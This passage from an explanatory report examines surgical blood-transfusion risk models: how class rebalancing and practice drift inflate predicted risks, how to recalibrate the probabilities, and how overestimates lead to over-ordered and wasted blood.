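The 2% in this example is realistic. In *Development and Validation of a Risk Model to Predict Intraoperative Blood Transfusion*, 2.3% of 816,618 surgical patients received red cells. With a 5% threshold, the rebalanced model would flag every patient with a true risk above about 0.1%.

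At a 50% cut-off, rebalancing makes a model flag more of the patients who need blood. But a reported risk of 50% from the rebalanced model corresponds to a true risk of 2%, so the developers could have flagged the same patients by training on the original data and lowering the cut-off to 2%.

### Measured effects on calibration

*Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) described this bias as already well known. Medical researchers continued to rebalance their data, and *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured how rebalancing affected logistic regression models.

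A simulation study of rebalancing covered 24 scenarios, with event rates of 1%, 10% or 30%, between 3 and 24 predictors, and 2,500 or 5,000 training patients. For each scenario, the researchers generated 2,000 training sets, fitted models with and without rebalancing, and tested them on 100,000 new simulated patients. Rebalancing never raised the median AUROC. The median calibration intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03 without rebalancing. With rebalancing, it was −4.5 or lower at a 1% event rate, so the predicted odds were at least 90 times too high.

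The same team then used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had cancer. The models predicted cancer from the woman's age, the tumour's largest diameter and the number of small projections inside it. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for all training methods. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 for models trained on the original data and −1.32 to −1.50 for those trained on rebalanced data. The models trained on rebalanced data therefore predicted odds of cancer that were about four times too high.

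At a cut-off of 50%, ordinary logistic regression detected only 31% of the cancers. Rebalancing raised this to about 70%. Lowering the cut-off to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data, raised it by about as much, with similar specificity.

The overestimates would have led to unnecessary referrals to specialist cancer surgeons. At thresholds of 30% and above, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so using them was worse than referring nobody. By the odds formula, women with a reported risk of 30% had a true risk of about 9%. Referring these women would mean about ten unnecessary referrals for each cancer found, whereas choosing a 30% threshold means accepting only two or three.

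*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with eight types of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The measured errors are close to the formula's prediction, an intercept of −ln[(1 − π) ÷ π].

| Data | Event rate | Intercept predicted by the formula | Measured, original data | Measured, undersampled data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
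| Simulated patients | 1% | −4.60 | −0.05 to 0.03 | −4.5 or lower | van den Goorbergh and colleagues |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | 0.06 | −1.50 | van den Goorbergh and colleagues |
| Coronary artery disease | 11% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | Andersen and colleagues |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | Andersen and colleagues |

Across the ten datasets, oversampling and SMOTE slightly lowered the AUROC, and undersampling made no clear difference. Undersampling noticeably raised the AUROC in only one dataset, on low blood sugar in intensive care, from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

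In another dataset, the "original" model of cardiovascular death, supposedly built without rebalancing, had probably used class weights already, which would explain its poor calibration. Its calibration intercept was −3.30, close to the −3.5 or so that full rebalancing would give, since about 3% of those patients died.

More flexible algorithms mostly have the same problem. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested six algorithms in 18 simulated scenarios. At a 2% event rate, only models trained without imbalance correction had calibration intercepts centred on zero. Random forests trained on oversampled data often stayed well calibrated in the simulations, but they overestimated risk in real intensive care patients. Rebalancing slightly improved ranking for random forests and support vector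 machines, so it can be worth trying if the developers then recalibrate the probabilities.

Studies that promote rebalancing rarely check whether it harms calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found no calibration measure in any of the 71 empirical studies it reviewed. It also cites a study of 1,566 prediction models from four health databases, in which random over- and undersampling generally did not raise the AUROC and led to overestimated risks.

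### Transfusion models built this way

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of a dynamic nomogram model for intraoperative blood transfusion*, present an online tool for use during surgery. They selected 705 patients who had received blood and 705 who had not, and after exclusions 41.5% of the remaining 1,017 had received it. The tool's threshold for advising a transfusion is a predicted probability above 51.5%. They do not report the hospital's overall transfusion rate. A prediction of 51.5% would correspond to a true probability of about 3% if that rate was 2%, and about 14% if it was 10%.

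Li and colleagues describe no correction for this sampling in their methods or results. They report good calibration, but they checked it on patients from the same artificial mix, and their goodness-of-fit test rejected the model (*p* < 0.01). They also measured body temperature at the start of the transfusion in patients who received blood, but at the start of the operation in those who did not. Temperature was one of the model's strongest predictors, and some of that strength may come from the difference in timing.

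In Yin and colleagues' study of children's heart surgery, combining SMOTE with undersampling lowered the AUROC for red cell transfusion from 0.871 to 0.847. The team chose this combination because it raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who receive blood. As with the ovarian tumours, lowering the threshold might have had much the same effect. Only 2% of the children received platelets, an imbalance of 48 to 1, so a model trained on the balanced data could predict a 50% risk for a child whose true risk was 2%. Yin and colleagues left calibrating the probabilities to future work.

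The expected error is smaller in *Machine learning-based prediction of intraoperative blood transfusion in major surgery* (Verzellesi, Merolle and colleagues, 2026). Its gradient boosting model used class weights, but 35.7% of the 1,858 patients in Reggio Emilia had received blood, so the weights would multiply the odds by only about 1.8. A true risk of 20% would then appear as about 31%. The main article describes no recalibration, and the calibration results are in a supplement.

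Developers who know that rebalancing can inflate predicted risks can still make the same error. Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, cite the warnings about rebalancing and avoid SMOTE for that reason. But they used class weights in their model of death after heart surgery, and they say the weights improved sensitivity "without distorting the data". With a death rate of 8%, those weights multiply the odds by 11.5, so their web application could show a 50% risk of death for a patient at average risk. Their methods include tuning the threshold but not recalibrating the probabilities.

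### Falling transfusion rates

A model that is accurate at first can come to overestimate risk as practice changes, which is one form of drift. Patients lose less blood in keyhole surgery, anaesthetists wait for lower haemoglobin levels before transfusing, and tranexamic acid reduces bleeding. According to estimates from the US national blood survey, hospitals transfused 13.8 million units of red cells in 2011 and 10.7 million in 2017, a fall of 23%, and the number changed little from then to 2021. These figures include medical as well as surgical patients.

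The trials described earlier suggest how far predictions could drift at one hospital. Restrictive thresholds reduced the share of patients who received blood by 42%, and tranexamic acid reduced it by 27%. If a hospital adopted both and the effects multiplied, patients with a predicted risk of 10% under an old model would have an actual risk of about 4%.

In *Development of machine learning models to predict perioperative blood transfusion*, Zang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the first 70% of 2,431 hip operations performed in Beijing between 2013 and 2021 and tested them on the rest. The share of patients who received red cells during surgery or within 72 hours fell from 26.9% in the earlier group to 21.4% in the later group. A model that assumed the earlier rate still held would predict that 197 of the 730 later patients would receive red cells, but only 156 did.

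Average blood loss fell from 1,114 ml to 883 ml, so changes in the operations probably account for much of the difference. Tranexamic acid and healthier patients do not seem to explain it. The published counts imply, by subtraction, that 87% of the earlier patients and 83% of the later ones received the drug, while the share with anaemia rose from 14% to 15%.

Zang and colleagues write that calibration was "below expectation", but readers cannot tell from their figures how much of the error came from drift. For all 14 models, the reported Brier score is exactly one minus the accuracy. That happens when researchers calculate the score from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, and a score calculated that way does not measure calibration. Zang and colleagues did split their patients by date, which revealed the falling rate. Yin and colleagues split theirs at random to avoid the effects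 of changing surgical technique, so their test could not detect drift.

The best-known example of a surgical risk model losing calibration is EuroSCORE, a European model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. It was built on data from operations in 1995. When its developers applied the logistic version to patients from 2010, it predicted that 7.6% would die, but only 3.9% did. They replaced it with EuroSCORE II in 2012.

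Not every model drifts this quickly. The Japanese complication models from the previous section were still almost perfectly calibrated on patients treated about a year later.

Drift can also make predictions too low, which is more dangerous because blood may not be ready for patients who bleed. This can happen when a hospital starts to accept harder cases or sends its simplest operations to a day-surgery centre. If the evidence for liberal transfusion after a heart attack changes practice, or the LIBERAL trial favours higher thresholds for older patients, some groups will receive more blood than they did in the past. A model updated on data from a blood shortage will also underestimate transfusions once supplies recover.

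### Correcting the probabilities

If rebalancing is the only fault and the developers have published the original event rate, π, a hospital can reverse the error without any new outcome data:

corrected odds = reported odds × π ÷ (1 − π)

With a 2% event rate, a reported risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. Dividing by 49, the ratio of non-events to events, gives odds of 0.0051, or a risk of about 0.5%. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues propose a correction based on this reasoning in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. In their simulations and an example from a stroke trial, the corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected rebalanced models, with the same AUROC.

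When the cause is drift, or a hospital does not know how the developers trained the model, it has to estimate the correction from local outcomes. The simplest method is an intercept update, which shifts every patient's log odds by the same amount:

new log odds = *a* + old log odds

The hospital chooses *a* so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. If a model predicts 3% on average and 1.5% of patients receive blood, *a* is about −0.7, which halves every patient's predicted odds. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, this correction brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03 in every scenario except one, where undersampling had left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without it to train a model with 24 predictors.

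The standard error of *a* depends mainly on the number of events and is at best about 1 ÷ √(number of events). A hospital with 150 transfusions a year can estimate the odds correction to within about 17% after one year. After one month, with 12 or 13 transfusions, the correction could be wrong by a factor of 1.7.

An intercept update does not help if the predictions are too spread out, as they often are after SMOTE. Carriero and colleagues found that it left calibration slopes unchanged. It did set the intercept to zero every time, but they estimated the correction on the same patients they used to test it, so no other result was possible. Correcting the spread requires a slope as well:

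new log odds = *a* + *b* × old log odds

Suppose an intercept update has corrected the average, but the remaining error has *a* = −1.56 and *b* = 0.6. A predicted risk of 2% is then correct, but a predicted risk of 20% should be 8%, and one of 0.5% should be 0.9%. As long as *b* is positive, correcting this error keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change.

Estimating two numbers takes more data, and a common rule of thumb is at least 100 events. In Ebrahim's tests, recalibration on 500 local patients largely worked, but at a hospital that transfuses 1.5% of its patients, a sample of that size would include only seven or eight transfused patients.

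Machine-learning researchers often call the two-number method Platt scaling. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines its limitations for models trained on undersampled data. Because the formula only shifts and stretches the log odds, it cannot straighten a calibration curve that bends.

In a 2016 analysis of nearly 3 million operations, researchers at the American College of Surgeons found that the college's online calculator slightly overestimated risk for patients at the lowest and highest risk and underestimated it for those in between. They removed this distortion by fitting a flexible curve to the predictions. The training and test patients came from the same years, so the analysis does not show how quickly the calculator's predictions become less accurate.

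Isotonic regression can correct a bend in the calibration curve without assuming its shape. It replaces each prediction *p* with a new one, *m*(*p*), chosen to minimise Σ(*y* − *m*(*p*))² while ensuring that *m* never falls as *p* rises. Here *y* is 1 for patients who had the outcome and 0 for the others. A program sorts patients by predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed rate falls from one group to the next. If four successive groups of 1,000 patients have 4, 12, 9 and 30 transfusions, it merges the middle two and gives both a risk of 1.05%.

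The result is a series of steps, so many patients get the same predicted risk. When there are few events, the steps are wide, and a small change in the data can move a whole group of patients across the threshold for ordering blood. A hospital would want data on several hundred transfusions before relying on this method.

A full refit estimates every weight or tree in the model from scratch, using recent patients. It is the only one of these methods that can capture a new relationship between the inputs and the outcome, for example after anaesthetists stop transfusing patients with moderate anaemia, but it needs by far the most data. In Ebrahim's simulations, even 3,000 training patients with about 90 events gave acceptable calibration no more than half the time. A hospital with 150 transfusions a year would need six years to collect ten times as many events, and by then the oldest records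 might reflect outdated practice. For most hospitals, correcting a large model's probabilities is more realistic than building a new model.

### Local transfusion rates in S-PATH

S-PATH uses local transfusion rates as an input, which partly corrects for drift. If patients start to lose less blood during hip replacements, the hospital can recalculate its transfusion rate for that operation, and predictions for later hip patients will fall without any retraining. Lou and colleagues mention this as an advantage. Unlike an intercept update, recalculating the rates also allows the correction to differ between operations.

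However, the correction always lags behind practice. In the 45-hospital study, the transfusion rates came from 2016 to 2019 and the predictions were for 2020 and 2021, so the midpoints of the two periods were three years apart. If a procedure's transfusion rate fell by 5% a year, the rate given to the model would be about 17% too high.

More frequent updates shorten the lag only for common operations. A hospital that performs a procedure 500 times a year can collect the minimum of 50 cases in about five weeks, although at a 5% transfusion rate only two or three of those cases would involve a transfusion. For a procedure performed ten times a year, collecting 50 cases takes five years, so the cases used to calculate the rate are on average two and a half years old.

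The local procedure rate also does not change how S-PATH uses its other 19 inputs. Suppose anaesthetists used to transfuse most patients whose haematocrit fell to 27% and now wait until it reaches 22%. The change would mainly affect patients with mild or moderate anaemia, who would no longer be transfused after a modest blood loss. A lower procedure rate would reduce predictions for everyone having the operation, but the model would still add the old amount of risk for a low starting haematocrit. Its predictions could then remain too high for mildly anaemic patients and become too low for severely anaemic ones, even if the average was right.

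## How overestimated risk leads to excess blood orders and transfusions

Rebalanced training data and outdated transfusion rates both raise predicted risks, so more patients cross the threshold for a blood order. The immediate result is over-ordering, which means running pre-transfusion tests or reserving blood for patients who are very unlikely to need it. Over-transfusion, which means giving patients blood they did not need, requires a second decision, usually by an anaesthetist during the operation. A hospital can therefore over-order heavily without giving much unnecessary blood.

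### A model that triples the odds

Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 operations a year on three groups of patients, and everyone who receives blood there needs it. Its model overestimates the odds of transfusion by a factor of three.

| Group | Patients | True risk | Patients who need blood | Risk the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 7,000 | 0.2% | 14 | 0.6% |
| Middle | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 5.8% |
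| High risk | 1,000 | 14.6% | 146 | 33.9% |

With calibrated predictions and a 5% threshold, the hospital would flag only the high-risk group, which includes 146 of the 200 patients who need blood and 854 who don't. With the inflated model, it would also flag the middle group, because patients with a true risk of 2% get a predicted risk of 5.8%. It would then flag 3,000 patients, including 186 of the 200 who need blood and 2,814 who don't.

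The AUROC is 0.886 either way, since tripling everyone's odds leaves the patients in the same order. Sensitivity rises from 73% to 93%, so a hospital that checked only these two measures would prefer the inflated model. Net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms, falls by more than half:

calibrated: (146 − 854/19) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0101

inflated: (186 − 2,814/19) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0038

The loss equals missing another 63 patients who need blood. If the hospital reserves two crossmatched units for each flag, it now reserves 6,000 units a year instead of 2,000. The extra 4,000 units cover 40 more patients who need blood, so the hospital reserves 100 extra units for each additional patient covered.

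### The same error with a cheaper order

The error costs much less if a flag leads only to a type and screen. The 2,000 extra tests would cost $31,500 at Medicare's price. *A maximum surgical blood ordering schedule* (Benzil, Auron and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of $53.73 per test for a large American hospital group. At that price, the extra tests would cost about $107,000, or $2,700 for each additional patient found. Unlike reservations, the tests don't keep blood from other patients.

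The extra testing finds one additional patient for every 49 unneeded tests, so it is worthwhile if missing a patient is more than 49 times as bad as an unneeded test. But a hospital that takes this view should have set its threshold below 2%, and at a threshold of 1% the calibrated and inflated models flag the same 3,000 patients.

| Model | Flagged at 5% | Missed at 5% | Net benefit at 5% | Flagged at 1% | Missed at 1% | Net benefit at 1% |
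|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1,000 | 54 | 0.0101 | 3,000 | 14 | 0.0158 |
| Odds tripled | 3,000 | 14 | 0.0038 | 3,000 | 14 | 0.0158 |
| Odds cut to a quarter | 0 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 | 54 | 0.0137 |

(The net benefits at 5% and 1% are not comparable with each other, because the two thresholds give false alarms different weights.)

Crossmatching needs a higher threshold, for the reasons given in the first section. For patients with a negative antibody screen, the hospital might consider failing to reserve blood that is needed only four times as bad as reserving blood that isn't, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%. In this example, the hospital would then reserve no blood if it used a calibrated model. If it used the inflated model, it would reserve 2,000 units for the high-risk group, and the net benefit would be −0.0068.

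The bottom row of the table shows the effect of underestimating risk. If the predicted odds are a quarter of the true odds, the high-risk patients have a predicted risk of 4.1%, just under the 5% threshold, and all 200 patients who need blood go into surgery without preparation. The 1% threshold still identifies 146 of them. The low threshold that suits a cheap test therefore also gives some protection against underestimation.

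The effect of a calibration error depends on how many patients have risks near the threshold. If the model in this example had reported a third of the true odds instead of a quarter, the high-risk group would have appeared at 5.4% and every order at the 5% threshold would have stayed the same. Real patients' risks are spread out instead of falling into three groups, so the numbers would change more gradually.

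### Reserved units, returns and waste

The 4,000 extra units in the example are reservations, and they can include the same bag of blood more than once, because a blood bank can release an unused unit and reserve it for another patient. If each reservation lasts two days, the extra orders keep about 22 more units reserved at any time, at a hospital whose surgical patients use perhaps one unit a day.

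In *Assessing Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows* (Lee, 2026), a blood bank worker in Seoul said that some doctors ask the blood bank to set aside far more blood than they need. The worker said this makes the hospital's stock look plentiful to the central blood centre that supplies it, even though little of that stock can be used in an emergency.

Hospitals track over-ordering with three measures, which Belayneh, Messele and colleagues (2013), in *Blood Requisition and Utilization Practice in Surgical Patients*, define as follows:

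crossmatch-to-transfusion ratio = units crossmatched ÷ units transfused

transfusion probability = patients transfused ÷ patients crossmatched

transfusion index = units transfused ÷ patients crossmatched

They consider blood use efficient when the ratio is at most 2.5, the probability at least 30% and the index at least 0.5. The ratio of 2 mentioned earlier is a stricter benchmark.

If each transfused patient in the example receives two units, the hospital uses 400 units a year. Including blood crossmatched late for missed patients, its crossmatch-to-transfusion ratio is 5.3 with the calibrated model and 15.1 with the inflated one, both far too high. If the hospital reserves two units for each flagged patient and each transfused patient uses two, about half of the flagged patients must receive blood to bring the ratio down to 2. A 5% threshold is therefore much too low for crossmatching,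 even when the predictions are right.

Belayneh and colleagues applied the measures to five months of surgery at a hospital in Gondar, Ethiopia, in 2012 and 2013. The hospital crossmatched 1,072 units and transfused 468, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio was 1.8 for emergency operations and 2.7 for planned ones. The team describes the other 604 units as "wasted", meaning only that the intended patient did not use them.

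The other two results from Gondar depend on how many patients had blood crossmatched, which the article gives as 982 in the text and 602 in its tables. With 602 patients, the transfusion probability is 47% and the transfusion index is about 0.77, both comfortably above the benchmarks for efficient use. With 982, they are 29% and 0.48, both just below the benchmarks.

More recent figures from the region are somewhat worse. *The practice of blood cross-match request and transfusion in surgical patients* reports that another Ethiopian hospital transfused 278 of 773 crossmatched units in 2021 and 2022, a crossmatch-to-transfusion ratio of 2.8. Khalifa, Elhassan and Ibrahim (2024), in *Maximum surgical blood ordering schedule for elective surgical procedures*, report that patients use only 30% of the blood crossmatched for planned surgery, which implies a ratio of 3.3. Hospitals with more resources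 have the same problem. Benzil and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 procedures at a hospital that already had an MSBOS, where 71% of the units issued for 215 cases came back unused.

Some unused blood goes to waste. Mitra, Garland and colleagues (2025) report in *Reducing blood wastage through introduction of a transfusion team* that staff waste up to 10% of blood components when resuscitating patients with critical bleeding, usually because the components spend too long out of cold storage. At a hospital in Lahore, expiry was the main cause of waste and plasma made up the largest share, according to *Pattern of blood utilization and blood wastage at blood bank*. Red cells keep for five or six weeks, so a bag reserved for several patients in turn can lose much of its shelf life.

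Lou and colleagues cite evidence that unnecessary crossmatching is associated with more discarded blood. How much is discarded depends heavily on whether the units leave the blood bank. One American academic hospital, described below, wasted 4.5% of the red cell units issued for surgery. If all 4,000 extra units in the example went to the operating rooms and staff wasted the same share, the hospital would discard 180 more units a year, almost half as many as its surgical patients use. It would probably discard far fewer if the units stayed in the blood bank's refrigerator.

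### Whether blood at hand leads to more transfusions

It seems plausible that an anaesthetist who is undecided about a transfusion will be more likely to give it if the blood is already in the room. There is no need to call the blood bank or wait, and a returned unit may go to waste. An example in an earlier section relied on this effect, but there is little evidence for it.

In *Hemostatic therapies and ambiguous abnormal bleeding in cardiac operating rooms*, 73 anaesthetists and 31 surgeons rated how much different factors influence their treatment of bleeding. The median rating for the availability of resources was 3 among anaesthetists and 2 among surgeons. This suggests that availability matters to clinicians, and more to anaesthetists, who usually give the blood. But the ratings are the clinicians' own impressions, and they could reflect shortages that stop someone from giving a product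 as well as an ample supply that encourages it.

Results from the American hospital that reduced its waste, however, are some evidence that having more blood at hand does not greatly increase transfusion. *Reducing perioperative red blood cell unit issue orders, returns, and waste* reports that requests to issue red cells for surgery fell from 358 to 282 a month, and that the number of units issued for each one transfused fell from 2.7 to 2.1. If the average number of units per request stayed the same, these two falls almost cancel out, and the number of units transfused changed by only about 1% even though anaesthetists had less blood at hand. The number and type of operations may also have changed, which would make the comparison less reliable.

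Studies of over-ordering do not always distinguish it from over-transfusion. Lee writes that habitual prescribing in Seoul led to unnecessary transfusions, but the doctor quoted in support said the department routinely ordered three units even when it did not transfuse them. Only one of the 14 participants raised unnecessary or inadequate transfusion itself.

The link between an inflated AI prediction and an unnecessary transfusion is therefore an inference. Lou and colleagues tested S-PATH on past operations at 45 hospitals, so its predictions could not have affected who received blood. But even a weak effect could matter. In the worked example, the inflated predictions produce 1,960 additional false alarms. If one in 50 of these patients received a unit only because it was available, the hospital would give unnecessary blood to 39 patients, about as many as the 40 extra patients whom the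 model correctly flags.

### The harm of too much blood and of late blood

Transfusion-associated circulatory overload, in which a transfusion adds more fluid than the patient's heart can handle, is the most common cause of death from transfusion in Britain. In their chapter of SHOT's annual report, Grey and Firth define it as new or worsening breathing trouble or fluid in the lungs, during a transfusion or within 12 hours of it, along with signs of fluid overload. A frail or small patient who receives an unnecessary second unit is clearly at risk. SHOT's *Transfusion-Associated Circulatory Overload (TACO)* (2025) calls tackling unnecessary and excessive transfusion a key part of reducing the risk, and SHOT has added this to the checklist that staff complete before giving blood.

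The table compares circulatory overload with delayed transfusion, using the British reports for 2025. The figures come from SHOT's *Transfusion-Associated Circulatory Overload (TACO)* (2026), the scheme's overview of the year by Narayan, Hughes and Poles, and its chapter on delays by McCullagh, Bolton-Maggs and Rosa.

| Reports in 2025 | Cases | Deaths | Other serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory overload | 214 | 24 | 29 |
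| Delayed transfusion | 308 | 15 | 11 |

The scheme recorded 54 transfusion-related deaths in total. SHOT's *Pulmonary Complications* (2026) describes lung complications as the largest category of transfusion deaths, and by subtraction they caused 27 of the 54. Besides overload, the category includes transfusion-related acute lung injury, a severe lung inflammation that antibodies in the donor's blood can trigger, and breathlessness that fits neither definition. Together, these two account for the category's other three deaths.

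The four British blood services issued about 2.16 million components (red cells, platelets and plasma) in 2025, according to AABB's *SHOT Report* (2026). The report puts the risk of death at about 1 in 40,000 components and of serious harm at 1 in 13,500. The risk of death is about 1 in 55,000 if patients who died because blood came late are excluded. The rate of reported circulatory overload is about 1 in 10,000.

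At those rates, the 39 unnecessary units in the worked example would cause one reported case of overload roughly every 250 years. The true rate is higher because staff do not recognise or report every case, but assessors judged only one of the 54 deaths to be definitely due to transfusion. In the threshold trials described earlier, the groups that received more blood had about the same death rate for most patients. A few dozen extra units therefore do little direct medical harm at a single hospital. The harm becomes appreciable only across a whole country, or if the extra blood goes mainly to frail patients.

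An unnecessary transfusion can also delay a patient's next operation. If the patient develops antibodies after the transfusion, they may have to wait four hours or more for compatible blood, as the laboratory times in the first section show.

Scarcity is the stronger argument against waste. Lou and colleagues say the sustainability of the American blood supply is under threat, so a discarded unit may be one that another patient needed. Patients whose need for blood was not predicted also use up scarce units, because the safest type O red cells for an emergency are RhD-negative. The Blood Stocks Management Scheme's survey of British hospitals, *Emergency blood component provision inventory practice survey*, lists these cells among the components in high demand.

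The number of patients who needed blood urgently is unknown, so the 15 deaths from delay can't show how risky a delay is for any one of them. The higher count of 24 deaths from overload therefore doesn't establish that too much blood is the greater danger. The trauma study described earlier suggests that for a patient who is bleeding fast, a delay of a few minutes can matter far more than the small risk from an unneeded unit.

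Better predictions would prevent only some of the delays. McCullagh and colleagues report that delays rarely have a single cause, and that poor communication, late recognition of bleeding and gaps in training recur year after year. One nurse or doctor in Lee's focus groups described waiting a long time for blood because no lift was free.

### Why clinicians over-order without a model

Hospitals ordered too much blood long before they had prediction models, so a model that overestimates risk may replace ordering that was already excessive. In *Challenges in reliable preoperative blood ordering* (2024), 23 surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and transfusion doctors interviewed at one large academic medical centre felt that ordering was often inconsistent.

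Some of their reasons concern the patient's risk. The people placing orders often lacked experience, staff turnover was high, surgeons and anaesthetists did not always share what they knew, and some clinicians had never heard of the hospital's MSBOS. A calibrated prediction could help with all of these problems. Other reasons concern the level of risk that justifies ordering blood. Clinicians disagreed about how harmful it is to prepare too much blood or too little, and about whether emergency blood is safe. A better model would not resolve these disagreements, because two clinicians could accept the same predicted risk of 3% and still place different orders.

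Caution can lead hospitals to test many more gallbladder surgery patients than will need blood. In *Assessment of routine pre-operative group and save testing in patients undergoing cholecystectomy*, O'Leary, Sherwood and colleagues (2024) reviewed 453 gallbladder removals at a London hospital trust. Staff had taken at least one sample for a type and screen (which British hospitals call a group and save) from 74% of the patients, but only five, or 1.1% of all patients, received blood within 30 days. None of the five needed emergency type O blood, and all were stable enough to wait for a full crossmatch.

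The materials cost £11 a test, not counting laboratory staff, or only about £3,800 a year for the trust. But senior theatre staff sometimes refused to start an operation until the patient had two valid samples, and some day-surgery patients ended up staying overnight.

O'Leary and colleagues attribute the testing to a lack of guidance, which leads inexperienced staff to order extra tests to be safe, and to a mistaken belief that taking samples in advance speeds up the supply of blood in a sudden haemorrhage. They argue that such a patient needs type O blood immediately, and that the laboratory can do its tests in the meantime. This is right for a torn artery but less convincing for a patient who bleeds steadily for an hour, when an earlier screen would allow a quick electronic crossmatch, or for one with antibodies. None of the 453 patients had an emergency transfusion, but that is compatible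 with a true rate of up to about 0.8%.

In Seoul, participants told Lee about standard orders of two or three units, and about plasma orders so large that the blood bank called to ask for a cancellation. The hospital was preparing to introduce a machine-learning tool that recommends a number of units for each chest surgery patient. Nobody had yet used the tool in practice, but staff expected it to reduce differences between cautious and adventurous doctors. They also feared that if it left too large a margin for bleeding, more blood would be returned unused or wasted.

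### Programmes that reduced over-ordering

The 18-hospital group in Ohio and Florida that Benzil and colleagues describe used to perform a type and screen on 65% of its surgical patients. In April 2023 it introduced an MSBOS that recommended the test for procedures in which at least 5% of patients received blood or the average was at least 0.3 units per patient. Specialists reviewed the list and negotiated changes. Six months later, the group added an electronic record alert that appeared when someone ordered the test for a procedure that did not require it.

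Over nine months, the hospitals did 4,166 fewer tests and saved $223,839. One hospital accounted for 41% of the reduction, and testing rose slightly at four others. If 65% of the 73,509 patients treated after the launch would otherwise have had a test, the overall reduction was about 9%. The group had aimed to eliminate 90% of unnecessary tests.

In its first three months the alert appeared 6,240 times, and clinicians cancelled the order in only 11% of cases. In another 37% they gave an acceptable reason to continue, such as anaemia or a bleeding disorder. A list based only on the procedure is wrong for these patients, and a model that included their blood results might not have triggered the alert.

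Benzil and colleagues conclude that the schedule was safe. Clinicians used emergency blood in 6 of 33,640 cases before the launch and 8 of 73,509 after it. (The article gives both rates as 0.0001%, but they are about 0.018% and 0.011%.) These results are reassuring, but with so few events, the true rate could have fallen by almost 80% or risen by about 75%. The schedule excluded emergency operations and patients with known antibodies, which removed some of the riskiest cases.

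Requiring fewer tests could also prevent some surgical delays. Before the new schedule took effect, 15 operations started late because the patient had no type and screen. About half of those patients would not have needed one under the new schedule.

The hospital that reduced its requests for issued blood examined more than the initial order. Its team used failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which people list how each step of a process can fail and then design remedies for the most important failures. The team found problems such as miscommunication and gaps in knowledge, so it changed how staff request and deliver blood, trained clinicians, added decision support to the electronic record, and gave feedback on blood use.

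Besides the 21% fall in requests, the share of issued red cell units that were wasted fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. The team estimates annual savings of $148,543 on blood and $546,093 on overheads. The overhead estimate is less certain because it includes costs, such as staff and equipment, that a hospital may continue to pay. Blood bank labour fell by only 8.9 hours a month. The team introduced all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much the decision support contributed.

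In the worked example, if the hospital sent its 4,000 extra units to the operating rooms, it would discard 180 of them at the old rate and 32 at the new one. Better handling of blood can therefore reduce the waste caused by a model that overestimates risk, although the reserved units would still be unavailable to other patients.

The largest reduction in testing came from a system with fixed rules. Two hospitals in Madrid built software that automatically generates preoperative test orders based on the patient's characteristics and the risk of the operation, and lets clinicians change them. Danford (2025), in *EHR-integrated clinical decision support reduces unnecessary preoperative tests*, summarises the results over 69 months, covering 78,388 operations before the system was introduced and 150,283 after. Blood typing fell by 50%, chest X-rays by 83%, electrocardiograms by 54% and other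 blood tests by 29%. The review *From static to dynamic* puts the total savings at more than €1 million.

Cancellations and adverse events did not increase. Sepsis after surgery fell from 0.2% to 0.08%, and early repeat operations fell from 3.16% to 2.54%. Doing fewer X-rays and blood tests is unlikely to prevent sepsis, so other aspects of care probably improved over those years. General trends may also explain some of the reduction in testing, but probably not all of it, because testing fell by half.

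The difference between Madrid and Ohio probably arose partly because clinicians in Ohio had already ordered the test and had to cancel it when the alert appeared. In Madrid, the software placed only the orders that its rules called for, and clinicians who wanted more had to add them. Automatic ordering would carry out a model's mistakes just as effectively. If the hospital in the worked example connected its inflated model to such a system with a 5% threshold, the system would order 2,000 extra tests a year unless clinicians removed them one by one.

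## What clinicians do when they see a prediction

A prediction changes a patient's care only if a clinician acts on it. Clinicians may ignore it, weigh it against what else they know, or follow it even when they have good reason not to.

The hospital from the first section operates on 10,000 patients a year, of whom 150 need red cells. Its model flags 3,250 patients for a type and screen and misses 6 of the 150. Suppose that clinicians working without the model would test 5,500 patients and miss 8 of the 150. Suppose also that they would recognise 4 of the 6 patients the model misses, for instance because a scan shows a tumour around a large vein, and that acting on such concerns would add 350 tests.

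| What clinicians do | Type and screens | Patients who need blood but have no test |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the model | 5,500 | 8 |
| Test only the patients it flags | 3,250 | 6 |
| Test flagged patients and others who worry them | 3,600 | 2 |

In this example, clinicians who follow the model rigidly miss four patients they would have caught on their own. Those who ignore it do 1,900 unnecessary tests and still miss the most patients.

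Few researchers have studied which of these responses is most common. Kingwell (2020), in *Predicting Complications After Spinal Surgery*, noted that little research had examined whether prediction models affect surgeons' own risk estimates. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, wrote that machine learning had not yet proved consistently useful in clinical practice. The best evidence comes from two linked trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, but neither involved blood orders.

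### Periop ORACLE

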